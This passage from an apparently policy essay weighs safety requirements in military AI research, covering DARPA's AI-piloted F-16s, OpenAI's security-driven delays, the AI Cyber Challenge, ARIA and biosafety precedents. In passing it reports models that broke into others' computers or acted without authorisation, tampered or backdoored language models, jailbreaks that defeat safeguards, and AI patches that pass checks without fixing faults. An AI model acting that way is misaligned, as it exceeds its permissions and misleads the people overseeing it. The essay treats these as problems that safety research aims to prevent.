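In 2026 the work moved from this special aircraft to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had controlled one of several jets fitted with a kit called VENOM. A pilot can switch between human and AI control at any time. The kit connects to the flight controls and sensors but leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), summarising a report in Stars and Stripes, notes that this keeps certification short, presumably because engineers do not have to approve the whole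 aircraft again each time the AI changes.

The team built up to that flight in stages. Ground tests and simulation went back to 2024 (Smith, 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). In June 2026, pilots flew the modified jets to check that they still worked safely with the new equipment, according to the Air Force Materiel Command. An AI agent did not take control until July, and a test pilot still handled the take-off and landing.

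Aerospace America reports that DARPA spent just over three years developing and installing the kit, and trained the AI agents through thousands of hours of simulation at the same time. It also reports that DARPA has invested more than $132 million in Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, the programme that now uses the jets. The published figures do not separate out the cost of the safety features, and part of the three years went on equipment that an AI pilot would have needed anyway.

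Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, told Aerospace America that the new flights are also a more demanding test. In the X-62A, the AI agents had "perfect" information and fought with simulated sensors. In the new jets, they must use the same radar and communications as human pilots and cope with the same gaps in their knowledge. They will start with basic dogfighting manoeuvres and then face a single opponent at growing distances. They will then fight two against two and finally four against four, which human pilots may need one or two years to master.

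This progression is slower than starting with the hardest task, but a failure is easier to understand when only two aircraft are involved. If an agent makes a strange turn in a battle of eight jets, engineers have to work out which of the other seven it was reacting to.

The F-16 flights suggest that a well-placed safety measure can speed up later experiments by making failures less harmful. They don't prove it, because DARPA did not run a second programme without the precautions for comparison. The benefit may also end with the experiments, since DARPA plans to pass the AI agents on to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which have no pilot on board to flip a switch. Even with a pilot on board, the switch doesn't help if the pilot fails to notice in time that the AI has misjudged a situation. Valpiani said that many hard questions remained about how far anyone can trust AI in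 combat.

### A company that did slow down

OpenAI is the clearest case of safety rules delaying AI development. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running its models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly soon, then examined the affected projects one by one. In August 2026 it reported that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. It had also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

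OpenAI also slowed its releases. In early August it expanded safety tests of a coming model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it held back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that advantage against unauthorised behaviour.

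OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged in November that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. The delays so far have lasted weeks or months, and OpenAI still released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month. OpenAI has not published what the changes cost, so outsiders can't compare the expense with the damage the controls may have prevented.

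Much of the disruption came from adding controls to a system already in use. OpenAI had to remove shared services that an attacker might exploit, separate risky tasks from the internet, and move existing projects to the new environment. In August, a significant number of projects were still waiting to be moved. This fits the argument that safety work is cheaper when done early. But OpenAI has not estimated what the same controls would have cost earlier, for example in 2024. Its engineers might also have defended against the wrong things at that time, because they had not yet seen what their models could do.

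One of OpenAI's solutions could suit a research funder. The company can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order from a central control system, whether or not researchers have built an off switch into their own programs, so every research team gets the protection without having to develop it. If DARPA similarly ran a shared test facility, a university team might need only a few days to use it, whereas building its own could take months.

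OpenAI's delays are a poor guide to what most defence-funded research would face. The company was training some of the most capable models in the world, and those models had already broken into other people's computers. A professor studying how small neural networks learn doesn't have that problem. Still, the case shows that safety rules can delay research, and anyone proposing strict controls for the most capable systems should expect similar delays.

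### When would a delay lose a lead over China?

The argument for speed depends on there being a rival who would use the time, and American officials usually have China in mind. A delay would give China an advantage only if the American lead is short enough for the delay to matter, the safety work delays the whole system, China is not losing time on similar problems, and the advantage lasts long enough to be useful.

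Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of a rival in software for coordinating drones, and a requirement adds three months of testing. If the rival keeps its pace, the lead shrinks to nine months, which may have no military effect. If the lead were only two months, the same tests would put the United States a month behind. That could be serious if a war began in that month, or if whoever was first could keep the other side from catching up. But if the drones' batteries won't be ready for another six months, the testing won't delay the drones.

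Open research should be considered separately, because it gives a country only a short lead over its rivals. When a university publishes a new training method, laboratories in all these countries can read it the same day. Three months of extra tests before publication would therefore delay them all. The country that turns the method into equipment fastest will gain most from it, and that depends more on engineers, factories and procurement than on the publication date.

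A military can lose more of its lead by fielding an unreliable system than by waiting to test it. Suppose the United States fields 1,000 drones in January without the three months of tests. In March the enemy discovers that a painted pattern makes them lose their way, and the drones are grounded for nine months while engineers retrain the software. With the tests, the drones would have arrived in April and kept flying. This kind of loss is more likely with AI than with human pilots, because all 1,000 drones run the same software and share the same weakness.

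The outcome would be different if the fault was minor, or if engineers could correct it overnight. The decision depends on how likely a serious fault is, how quickly an enemy would find it and how long it would take to fix. Safety research can help to estimate these, so an official who skips it to save time also loses some of the information needed to judge whether skipping it was wise.

Competition can distort that judgement. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that pressure to adopt AI quickly can make institutions less willing to tolerate deep evaluation and debate. They work at the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution, but the views are their own, and they present no measurements to support them. Their worry is plausible because it is easier to count the days a test would add than the failures it would have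 prevented had it not been cancelled.

Rules that apply to every competitor would reduce the problem. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, even if that held back its own models. If all competitors accept the same delay, none gains on the others, which also benefits a leading company. Such rules would be harder to apply to military research, because rival governments could not easily check each other's secret laboratories.

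### Paperwork, small firms and universities

Even a sensible requirement can turn into forms that nobody reads, and university researchers already complain about such paperwork. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American universities and federal agencies, lead researchers estimated that they spent about 44% of their time on federally funded projects meeting administrative and similar requirements rather than doing research. That figure includes writing proposals and reports, which no funder could abolish entirely, but it suggests that another form would burden researchers who already have too many.

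A fixed amount of paperwork is hardest on small projects. Suppose a safety report takes 100 hours at $100 an hour (both figures are invented), for a total of $10,000. That is less than 1% of a $1.5 million AI Forge award, but 20% of a first-phase open grant from the Air Force, which was worth about $50,000 in the programme that Howell and her colleagues studied. A start-up with three months to finish its project might reasonably decide not to apply.

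Small firms appear to have been leaving defence work. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that the number of small businesses receiving Pentagon contracts had fallen by 43% between 2011 and 2020, even though the total value of their contracts rose. The government was combining many purchases into fewer, larger contracts in those years, so paperwork is only one possible cause. There was no AI safety requirement at the time, so it could not have contributed to the decline.

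The rules that the Pentagon adopted in 2026 to speed up AI can also burden suppliers, even though they remove safety conditions. Holland & Knight expect tension between the department's demand for "any lawful use" of a model and the safety limits that companies normally put on their products. They suggest that some suppliers may have to develop two versions, one for the Pentagon and another for everybody else. A large company can probably afford that, but a start-up with ten engineers may have to choose between the Pentagon and its other customers.

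Documents can be worth the effort if someone uses them to make a decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain large training runs. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because new abilities bring new and complicated behaviour.

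Such a document can stop a training run, so its writers have a reason to get it right and its readers have a reason to look for flaws. A safety paragraph at the end of a five-page university proposal gives them neither reason if the funder pays the same amount whatever it contains. Researchers will soon learn which sentences the funder likes and copy them from one proposal to the next.

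## Could military safety research make weapons easier to use or help an adversary?

Some critics think military safety research could do harm even when it succeeds, whereas those who object to its cost, delays and paperwork accept that it is worth having. The research may make weapons easier to use, and rivals may learn from published results. Keeping the results secret would also withhold them from civilian developers who need them. The military may also call a system safe because it obeys its operator, which does little to protect the people it is used against.

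### More reliable weapons, more strikes?

Safety research that makes a weapon more dependable will probably lead commanders to use it more. DARPA has presented this as an advantage. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) quotes a 2022 solicitation for research on assured learning and reasoning, in which DARPA called trust "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy" and listed a faster pace of operations first among the likely benefits.

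More use can cancel out a gain in safety. Suppose a drone that selects its own targets hits the wrong people on 10% of its missions, so commanders send it out only ten times in a campaign, with an average of one wrong strike. If engineers cut the error rate to 2% and commanders then send the drone on 100 missions, the average rises to two wrong strikes, even though each mission is five times safer.

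Whether that is worse depends on what would have happened on the other 90 missions. If human pilots would have flown them with an error rate of 3%, they would have made 2.7 wrong strikes, and the better drone lowers the total from 3.7 to 2. If nobody would have flown them, the better drone doubles the number of wrong strikes and adds all the deaths commanders intended on those missions. To show that safety research does harm overall, a critic would need to estimate how much use rises with reliability, and Widder and colleagues offer no estimate.

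Opposing safety research to keep weapons unusable is also risky, because it works only if commanders refuse unreliable weapons, and under pressure they may use them anyway. People near the target would then be harmed by errors that the research could have prevented. Safety research can also provide a reason not to deploy a system. IARPA's work on sabotaged models, for example, found no method that could guarantee a large language model had not been tampered with.

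### A reliable system is not a restricted one

Making a system reliable does not determine what its owner may do with it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, over the company's safeguards against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, was largely about which uses were permitted. In October Vincent reported that the dispute was still going on and had left the relationship "sharply fractured".

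Near-perfect facial recognition in camera footage protects people during a hostage rescue. If a government uses it to identify everyone who attended a protest, its accuracy makes the surveillance more complete, so no improvement in the model could resolve an objection to that use. Autonomous weapons are less clear-cut, because some people object to them in principle and others object only until the technology is good enough.

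A restriction doesn't make a system reliable either. A model that refuses every forbidden request may still misread a satellite image in a permitted task.

There is a reasonable case for the Pentagon's demand that contracts allow every lawful use. Elected governments and courts, unlike software suppliers, answer to the public for how the armed forces behave. An army may also worry that a supplier's limits could block a lawful operation halfway through. But if the law permits something it should not, such a contract removes one of the remaining checks.

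Requiring safety work in military research can make systems more reliable, but it does little to limit how armies use them. A university team that makes recognition software harder to fool has no say in whom an army later targets with it. Those limits have to come from laws, contracts or rules such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

### Does "basic research" hide a military purpose?

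Researchers who take defence money often treat basic research as morally different from weapons work. Widder and colleagues argue that this distinction gives academics "moral wiggle room" and obscures their part in preparing for war.

They started with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's public grants database, including 9,292 from the Pentagon. After discarding files in other formats, they had 7,187 PDF documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They built a searchable database, used software to group solicitations with nearly identical titles, and sorted passages into 40 topics by the words they contained. These tools helped them choose documents to read closely, including three long-running series of basic research solicitations and a set of DARPA solicitations about AI on the battlefield.

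Several of the basic research calls have a plain military purpose. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship supports university scientists, and its 2024 call is for "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind. But the work must relate to long-term national security needs, and the programme's aims include training students for the defence workforce. The Army suggests in another call that research on laser sensing could help artillery find its targets.

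Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". In a call for proposals, the funder praises a technique, admits a flaw that keeps it from working in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix it. In a 2018 call, the funder complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Later calls presented military AI as inevitable while acknowledging much the same weaknesses. Research on robustness fits this pattern because it removes faults that prevent AI from being used on the battlefield.

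The study is good evidence of what military funders hope for but weaker evidence of what researchers do, because a professor can add a sentence about national security to a proposal and then do the work she had already planned. The study did not follow the resulting grants, and it calls its analysis "indicative" rather than a full survey. It also did not count how many basic research calls mention weapons, so its examples could be typical or unusually blunt.

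Alignment researchers who take DARPA money have replied that category 6.1 pays for fundamental science, much as the National Science Foundation does, and that DARPA has other categories for applications. They add that the Pentagon will build AI whether or not they take part, and that its systems would be less well aligned if everyone who cared about alignment refused its money. They also think the Pentagon has a strong motive to solve alignment, since it cannot field a system that pursues hidden goals.

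Both sides can be right about the same grant, because a study of how neural networks learn is not weapons development, but the Army may still pay for it in the hope of better targeting. The comparison with the National Science Foundation is weakest when a call for proposals favours work that serves military needs, because the funder is then choosing scientific questions for military reasons.

Alignment researchers have to show that their particular work makes the Pentagon's AI systems less dangerous. The argument that the Pentagon will build AI anyway is not enough on its own, since an engineer could use it to justify designing a better warhead. If an equally good team would otherwise take a grant, accepting or refusing it changes little.

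### What DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found

Publishing safety research also gives rivals access to it. DARPA faced this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition held from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The competition used AI to protect ordinary software rather than to make AI itself safer, but attackers can also use tools that find flaws.

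Forty-two teams entered, and DARPA (2024) awarded each of the seven finalists $2 million. In 2025 the finalists' systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours, according to *SoK*, a systematic study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The systems examined copies of open-source programs such as curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in these copies.

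A system had to prove that a flaw was real by producing an input that triggered it, such as a file that made the program crash. It could then write a patch to fix the flaw, rebuild the program and check that the same input no longer triggered it. A patch earned up to six points and a triggering input up to two, because the organisers wanted to reward whatever helped developers most.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that computing and language models for the final cost $359,000 in total, or about $152 per successful task.

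The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that outside engineers reproduced 27 issues, although some did not count as security problems under the projects' own rules.

### Did the release help attackers?

To compete and accept the prizes, the finalists had to agree to release their systems as open-source software. A hospital's software supplier can therefore use the systems to look for flaws, and so can a foreign intelligence agency. An input that triggers a flaw is more useful to an attacker than a patch, because the resulting crash shows where to start, even though it doesn't by itself let the attacker in.

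The harm from publication depends on what attackers could already do. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a fuzzer, an older kind of tool that feeds a program altered inputs until it fails. Under ideal conditions, the fuzzer alone triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists' systems triggered 22 that it had missed, about a third of the total. Those 22 are a rough measure of what the new systems added for both attackers and defenders. The proportion could be different for real flaws, and a well-funded spy agency probably has better tools than a standard fuzzer.

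Defenders benefit from finding a flaw only when someone repairs it, though one good patch protects everyone who installs it. After the competition, the team behind FuzzingBrain used the system to find 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Woeste reports that the people who maintain these projects had confirmed 43 of the vulnerabilities and patched 36. The other 26 vulnerabilities had no reported fix, and an attacker running the same software might find them too.

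Some of the patches were wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that 83.8% of the patches from the winning team, Team Atlanta, were accurate, compared with 23.3% for FuzzingBrain. Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation describes a later review of 630 AI-written patches, in which 20% to 40% passed every automatic check but were incorrect. If a program gets stuck in an endless loop, for instance, an AI system may add an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. A bad patch can be worse than no patch if people believe they are protected because of it.

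The effect of sharing research on AI models themselves depends on the result. If a rival learns how to stop its drones from firing by mistake, both countries are less likely to end up in a war by accident. But American troops lose a way to hide from those drones if the rival learns how to make them ignore printed patterns. The same training method may serve both purposes, so researchers can't always tell in advance which use will matter more.

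### What secrecy costs civilian developers

Classifying results is the usual way to keep them from rivals, but it also keeps them from civilian developers, as it did with the 1970 report by Willis Ware's task force. Current policy favours open publication of fundamental research, and AI Forge asks its teams for open-source results. Secrecy is therefore a bigger danger for safety work on military prototypes than for fundamental research.

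The AI Cyber Challenge kept back much less. DARPA had the tools released openly, while engineers checked the newly discovered flaws and reported them privately to maintainers, giving them a chance to fix the flaws before attackers learned of them. AI safety researchers could similarly publish a method for detecting hidden triggers without publishing a trigger that works on a drone already in service.

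Delaying publication works less well if nobody can fix the weakness. A general trick for making language models ignore their safeguards might work on every model for years, so a short delay would achieve little. Biologists have faced a similar problem. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, recall that after scientists made a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals, restrictions on publishing the research lasted only a few months. A freeze on federal funding lasted until 2017. Grinbaum and Adomaitis want research on powerful language models to face the kind of risk assessment that biology uses for such experiments.

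Releasing a system openly doesn't guarantee that others can use it. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that more than half a year after the competition, all seven systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 rented machines and a cloud environment that had since closed. An intelligence agency could pay engineers to rebuild that environment, but the volunteers who maintain much open-source software could not, so an incomplete release may help attackers more than defenders.

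Chin and colleagues adapted Atlantis to run on an ordinary local computer system and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them severe. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now hosts their software. DARPA and ARPA-H, the government's agency for high-risk health research, offered $1.4 million to teams that used the systems on important real-world software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, by the time the offer ended in March 2026.

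Anyone who runs the repaired programs is a little safer, including the hospitals that ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* names as beneficiaries. The Pentagon also benefits where it uses the same software. The winning teams received prizes of up to $4 million, and CyberScoop reported that they planned to put most of the money into further research or look for ways to sell the technology.

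Maintainers have had a more mixed experience with AI tools in general. Chin and colleagues note that curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written reports, many of them unconfirmed, overwhelmed its reviewers. The competition's organisers confirmed each flaw before reporting it to try to avoid adding to that burden.

### Safe for whom?

In 2010 DARPA asked for a camera that could recognise what people were doing and predict what they would do next. Widder and colleagues reproduce a diagram from the call in which a boy carrying an object approaches a soldier, and the camera predicts that he will hand it over. The soldier needs a warning if the object is a bomb, but if the camera mistakes the boy for a threat, the soldier may shoot him.

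A test designed only around the soldier's needs could lead the funder to choose the wrong system. Suppose System A detects 99% of attackers at a checkpoint but flags 5% of innocent people, while System B detects 97% and flags 0.5%. If one person in 10,000 is an attacker, then for every 10,000 people screened, System A flags about 450 more innocent people than System B and catches an average of 0.02 more attackers, or about 22,500 extra false alarms for each extra attacker caught. Some commanders might still prefer System A, but they should have to see both the detection rates and the false alarm rates before choosing.

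The Pentagon defines safety as more than obedience. Its ethical principles cover unintended bias, and its directive on autonomous weapons aims to prevent unintended attacks. Obedience also protects civilians when an operator notices a mistake and orders a drone to stop. But a drone that reliably carried out an unlawful order would pass a test of control. Safeguards against unintended bias and attacks have the same limit, because they do not cover harm that the operator intends.

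Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose giving the people affected by military AI a binding veto. They argue that reviews and ethics statements change little if nobody has the power to say no. For surveillance systems, representatives of the monitored communities would have as much decision-making power as technical experts. The veto would apply only to defined risks, such as breaches of international law, and could be appealed.

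The proposal is unclear about what such a veto would cover. At first Sahoo and colleagues limit it to the transfer and use of research, leaving inquiry and publication free. Later they say affected communities should be able to block projects at the funding stage. They support their case with a simple mathematical model, but they assume in it that a veto is fully enforceable, so the model cannot show that one would work. It would also be hard to decide who speaks for people in a future war zone, and an enemy government might try to influence the choice. Reporting harm to bystanders separately in every relevant test would be a much smaller step, which a research funder could take by itself.

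### Would civilian funding avoid the problem?

If military money brings these difficulties, a civilian agency could pay for safety research instead. Britain has tried this through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a civilian body that funds ambitious research in a similar style to DARPA. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million in funding.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. For an electricity grid, engineers and AI tools would first write a mathematical model of the grid's behaviour and define what must never happen, such as a widespread blackout. Developers would then train an AI controller and produce a proof that the chance of a blackout stayed below a stated figure. A separate program would check the proof before the controller could run.

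The guarantee would hold only under the stated assumptions, as with DARPA's proofs for aircraft software. For example, if the engineers forget that ice can bring down a power line, the proof doesn't cover that failure.

The programme covered mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA (2025) planned to give one organisation £18 million for the machine learning, nearly a third of the programme's money. It wanted strict security for this work, and Dalrymple expected much of the research not to be public by default. Secrecy can therefore be a problem in civilian safety research too.

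ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. Commercial models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said the agency would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It also judged that countries were now less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time, so it turned to making society more resilient.

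According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity, and Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director. Some earlier work continued, including a study of medicine supply chains for which researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active research at universities such as Oxford, York and Bristol.

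These changes do not mean that the programme failed. Stopping an £18 million project that companies were about to make unnecessary was probably a good decision. But the programme has not yet shown that its methods can make an advanced AI system safe in everyday use. It is therefore better evidence that a civilian agency can fund this kind of research than that the research will succeed.

Civilian funding answers some of the objections. A mathematician at Oxford does not have to explain how her work would help artillery, and a programme on medicine supplies has no reason to measure safety by obedience to a commander. But civilian funding does not stop armies from using the results. ARIA plans to publish its tools openly, and a drone maker could use them to prove that its flight software works. Dalrymple's own example of what the tools might protect was a secure connection for critical infrastructure,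 including radar.

People and methods also move between military and civilian research. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme builds on evidence from HACMS, DARPA's programme on secure drone software. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

A civilian institution's priorities can also change. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, changed direction after the government called on it to do more for defence and security. Computer Weekly reports that the institute closed, completed or spun out 78 research projects that did not fit the new strategy.

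A civilian agency could take over much of the general research on interpretability and robustness that DARPA now funds. But it could not easily examine a secret military prototype, because its researchers would need access to the code, the test data and the plans for using the prototype. Someone inside the military programme, or an outsider with clearance, would still have to do that.

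## What forms could a requirement take?

A rule requiring safety work in military research projects would leave open who checks the work, what they look for and what happens if they find a problem. Most answers fit one of five designs. A funder can review a project before paying for it, score every team on safety, reserve a fixed share of the budget for safety work, bring in independent testers, or check the technology when it passes to industry.

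To compare these forms, suppose DARPA pays five teams for three years to write planning software for robots that carry supplies around a military depot. The planner determines each robot's route and when it stops. One team's planner has a fault that nobody has noticed. It gives more weight to its stored map than to its camera, so if the map shows a clear aisle, the robot may drive into a person kneeling there.

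| Design | Who judges | What it would catch | What it would miss | How a team could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before funding | A university committee or outside experts | Dangerous aims and missing precautions | Faults that arise during the work | Describe the project as harmless |
| Safety score | The programme manager, using a published measure | Faults that the measure covers | Everything else | Tune the software to the test |
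| Fixed share of the budget | Accountants and the programme manager | Questions nobody would otherwise pay to study | Faults that nobody chooses to study | Relabel ordinary work as safety |
| Independent testing | Specialists with no stake in the result | Faults the team overlooked or preferred not to find | Failures in conditions the testers did not try | Submit a specially prepared version |
| Check at hand-over | The agency and the new owner | Risks that come with new users | Results that spread through papers and people | Rebuild the product from published work |

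### Review before funding: recombinant DNA

Reviewers of the robot proposals could ask how the machines will avoid people. They could not find the map fault, because nobody has written the software yet. But they can set precautions in advance, and biologists have fifty years of experience doing this.

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease, partly because many researchers worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in people. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, turned their proposals into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants.

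The precautions depended on the risk. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes four levels of laboratory, from simple ones for harmless organisms to sealed ones with airlocks and protective clothing. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, preferred guidelines to legislation because he could revise them more easily. Congress considered at least twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979 and passed none.

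The first guidelines were hard to change because they contained no procedure for revision. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that by 1978 the guidelines had proved unnecessarily strict. That December, NIH issued a new version with a revision procedure. In January 1980 it relaxed the rules for many experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and in 1981 it exempted work with that strain.

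LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on NIH's advisory committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the whole episode set the research back by two or three years at most. He also explains that a funding condition was enough because most of the money for this research was federal, and few scientists could afford to lose it. NIH used this power to penalise Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, after he tried the technique on two patients abroad without authorisation in 1980. The penalties affected his existing grants and, for three years, his ability to win new ones.

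Accounts differ on why companies followed the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine writes that federal agencies compelled them to, while Johnson, writing at the time, calls their compliance mostly voluntary. Walters recalls companies such as Genentech submitting proposals voluntarily, which supports Johnson's version.

This research caused no new epidemic in the next three decades. The guidelines may have had little to do with this, since the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared. The guidelines are better evidence that a funder can impose a safety condition on a whole field and relax it as knowledge improves, without doing the field lasting harm. The delay of two or three years was substantial, though, and might have been shorter if NIH had planned for revisions from the start.

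AI differs from this case because private money dominates the field, but part of the biological system might still help. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that institutions that receive federal money for recombinant DNA research must apply the guidelines to all such research, including projects without federal funding. If DARPA copied this rule, a university that accepted one grant for the robot planner would have to follow the safety rules in all its AI research, but a frontier AI company could refuse the grant.

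### The changing rules on dangerous pathogens

A narrower set of American rules covers experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2014 the Obama administration paused some of this research, and a review framework followed in 2017. New rules in May 2024 extended special reviews to more experiments, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). A year later President Trump suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous and ordered new rules to replace the 2024 ones. By that September the White House had missed its own deadline (Reason, 2025), and it did not issue the new policy until July 2026.

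The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires lead researchers to state in writing whether their proposed work could have any of seven dangerous results, such as helping a pathogen spread. If it could, a university committee of at least five experts weighs the risks and benefits with the researcher. A single national body then has about 90 days to review the project and make a recommendation to the funder. Research that meets the full definition of dangerous gets no federal money.

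Most researchers will answer no, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of those answers each year. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose existing grants and up to five years of federal life-sciences funding. The audits and penalties give researchers a stronger reason to answer honestly than an unchecked form would.

The policy's weak point is how it defines the research it covers. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories could stop research needed to protect against future outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,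 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead.

虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had written its own detailed requirements. Those were due in mid-November, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed them as pending late that month. Some researchers have therefore waited well over a year to learn whether they may continue.

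A similar rule for AI would be even harder to word. Almost any improvement in a robot's planning could also help a weapon navigate, so a rule covering "research that could make AI more dangerous" might apply to the entire programme. Reviewers would do better with narrower questions, such as whether the robots will operate near people and who can stop them.

### DARPA's own reviews and the Institute for Progress proposals

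DARPA has tried reviews on a smaller scale. The Congressional Research Service reports that DARPA required managers of neuroscience programmes to consult an independent panel on ethical, legal and social questions when they started a project. The agency later added a visiting scholar on these questions, whose listed duties did not include any power to stop work.

Precautions can address only part of the danger, as a 2018 dispute over DARPA's Insect Allies programme shows. DARPA wanted to use insects to carry viruses that would change the traits of growing crops, for instance to protect them during a drought. It planned from the beginning to keep the tests inside secure greenhouses. A group of scientists and lawyers objected that a simplified version could serve as a weapon against almost any crop. A greenhouse helps prevent an accidental release, but it doesn't stop a government from copying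 the method and releasing the insects on purpose.

In 2014 the National Academy of Sciences recommended that agencies screen every project for ethical and social problems, review the worrying ones, monitor the research, and correct it midway if necessary. It also recommended that they consult the public where appropriate and periodically re-examine the whole process. With monitoring, someone might discover the map fault after the robot software exists. DARPA says it adopted a strategy based on this advice and considers the strategy effective, partly because of "positive feedback" from specialists in the field. That is weak evidence because it does not show that any project changed.

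The Institute for Progress's *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023) proposes forecasting misuse to make these judgements more precise. Before DARPA approves a programme, forecasters would estimate the chance that an adversary will steal, copy or misuse the technology within a given period, and how much damage that would do. Security experts would then challenge the estimates. DARPA could use them to stop a programme, or to develop a defence against the technology before developing the technology itself.

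A single estimate of 10% can't be proved right or wrong, but if a forecaster gives that figure for 50 events, about five of them should happen. The institute therefore wants mostly short-term forecasts that DARPA can check while the forecasters still work there. It cites research in which one hour of training improved accuracy by about 14% over a year. However, skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over to the rare disasters decades away that matter most.

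The institute suggests that a dedicated team, DARPA's existing Tech Council or the programme managers themselves could do this work. It recognises that managers know the technology best but may play down the risks of projects they support. It also wants DARPA to add to the eight questions it asks about every new programme. Managers would have to say how quickly an adversary could develop the same technology, how likely it is to spread and with what consequences, and which kinds of risk are acceptable. These proposals would improve DARPA's decisions, but they would not by themselves require a research team to do any safety work.

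### Scoring every team on safety

An agency can also announce a safety metric in the solicitation and publish every team's result, as DARPA did with accuracy in speech recognition. In the depot programme, the agency could report how often each planner endangers people and how quickly it delivers supplies.

The score will reflect the map fault only if the test includes outdated maps. A manager who hasn't thought of this will leave them out, and all five teams may then neglect the problem too. DARPA should therefore probably let teams and outsiders suggest additions to the test, especially after accidents with similar robots.

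DARPA can go further and fund the safeguard itself, as it did in Safe Genes, a programme on gene editing. One concern was the gene drive, a genetic change that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population and is hard to reverse once released. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) explains that the Safe Genes teams developed ways to control, counter and reverse the effects of gene editing, with advice from experts in medicine, law and ethics.

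The equivalent for robots would be a stop system that works with any team's planner. Safe Genes shows that a safeguard can be an interesting enough research problem to merit its own programme, but its teams had joined to work on safeguards. The robot teams want to build a fast planner, and they would probably put less effort into a stop system unless their funding depended on it.

### A fixed share of the budget

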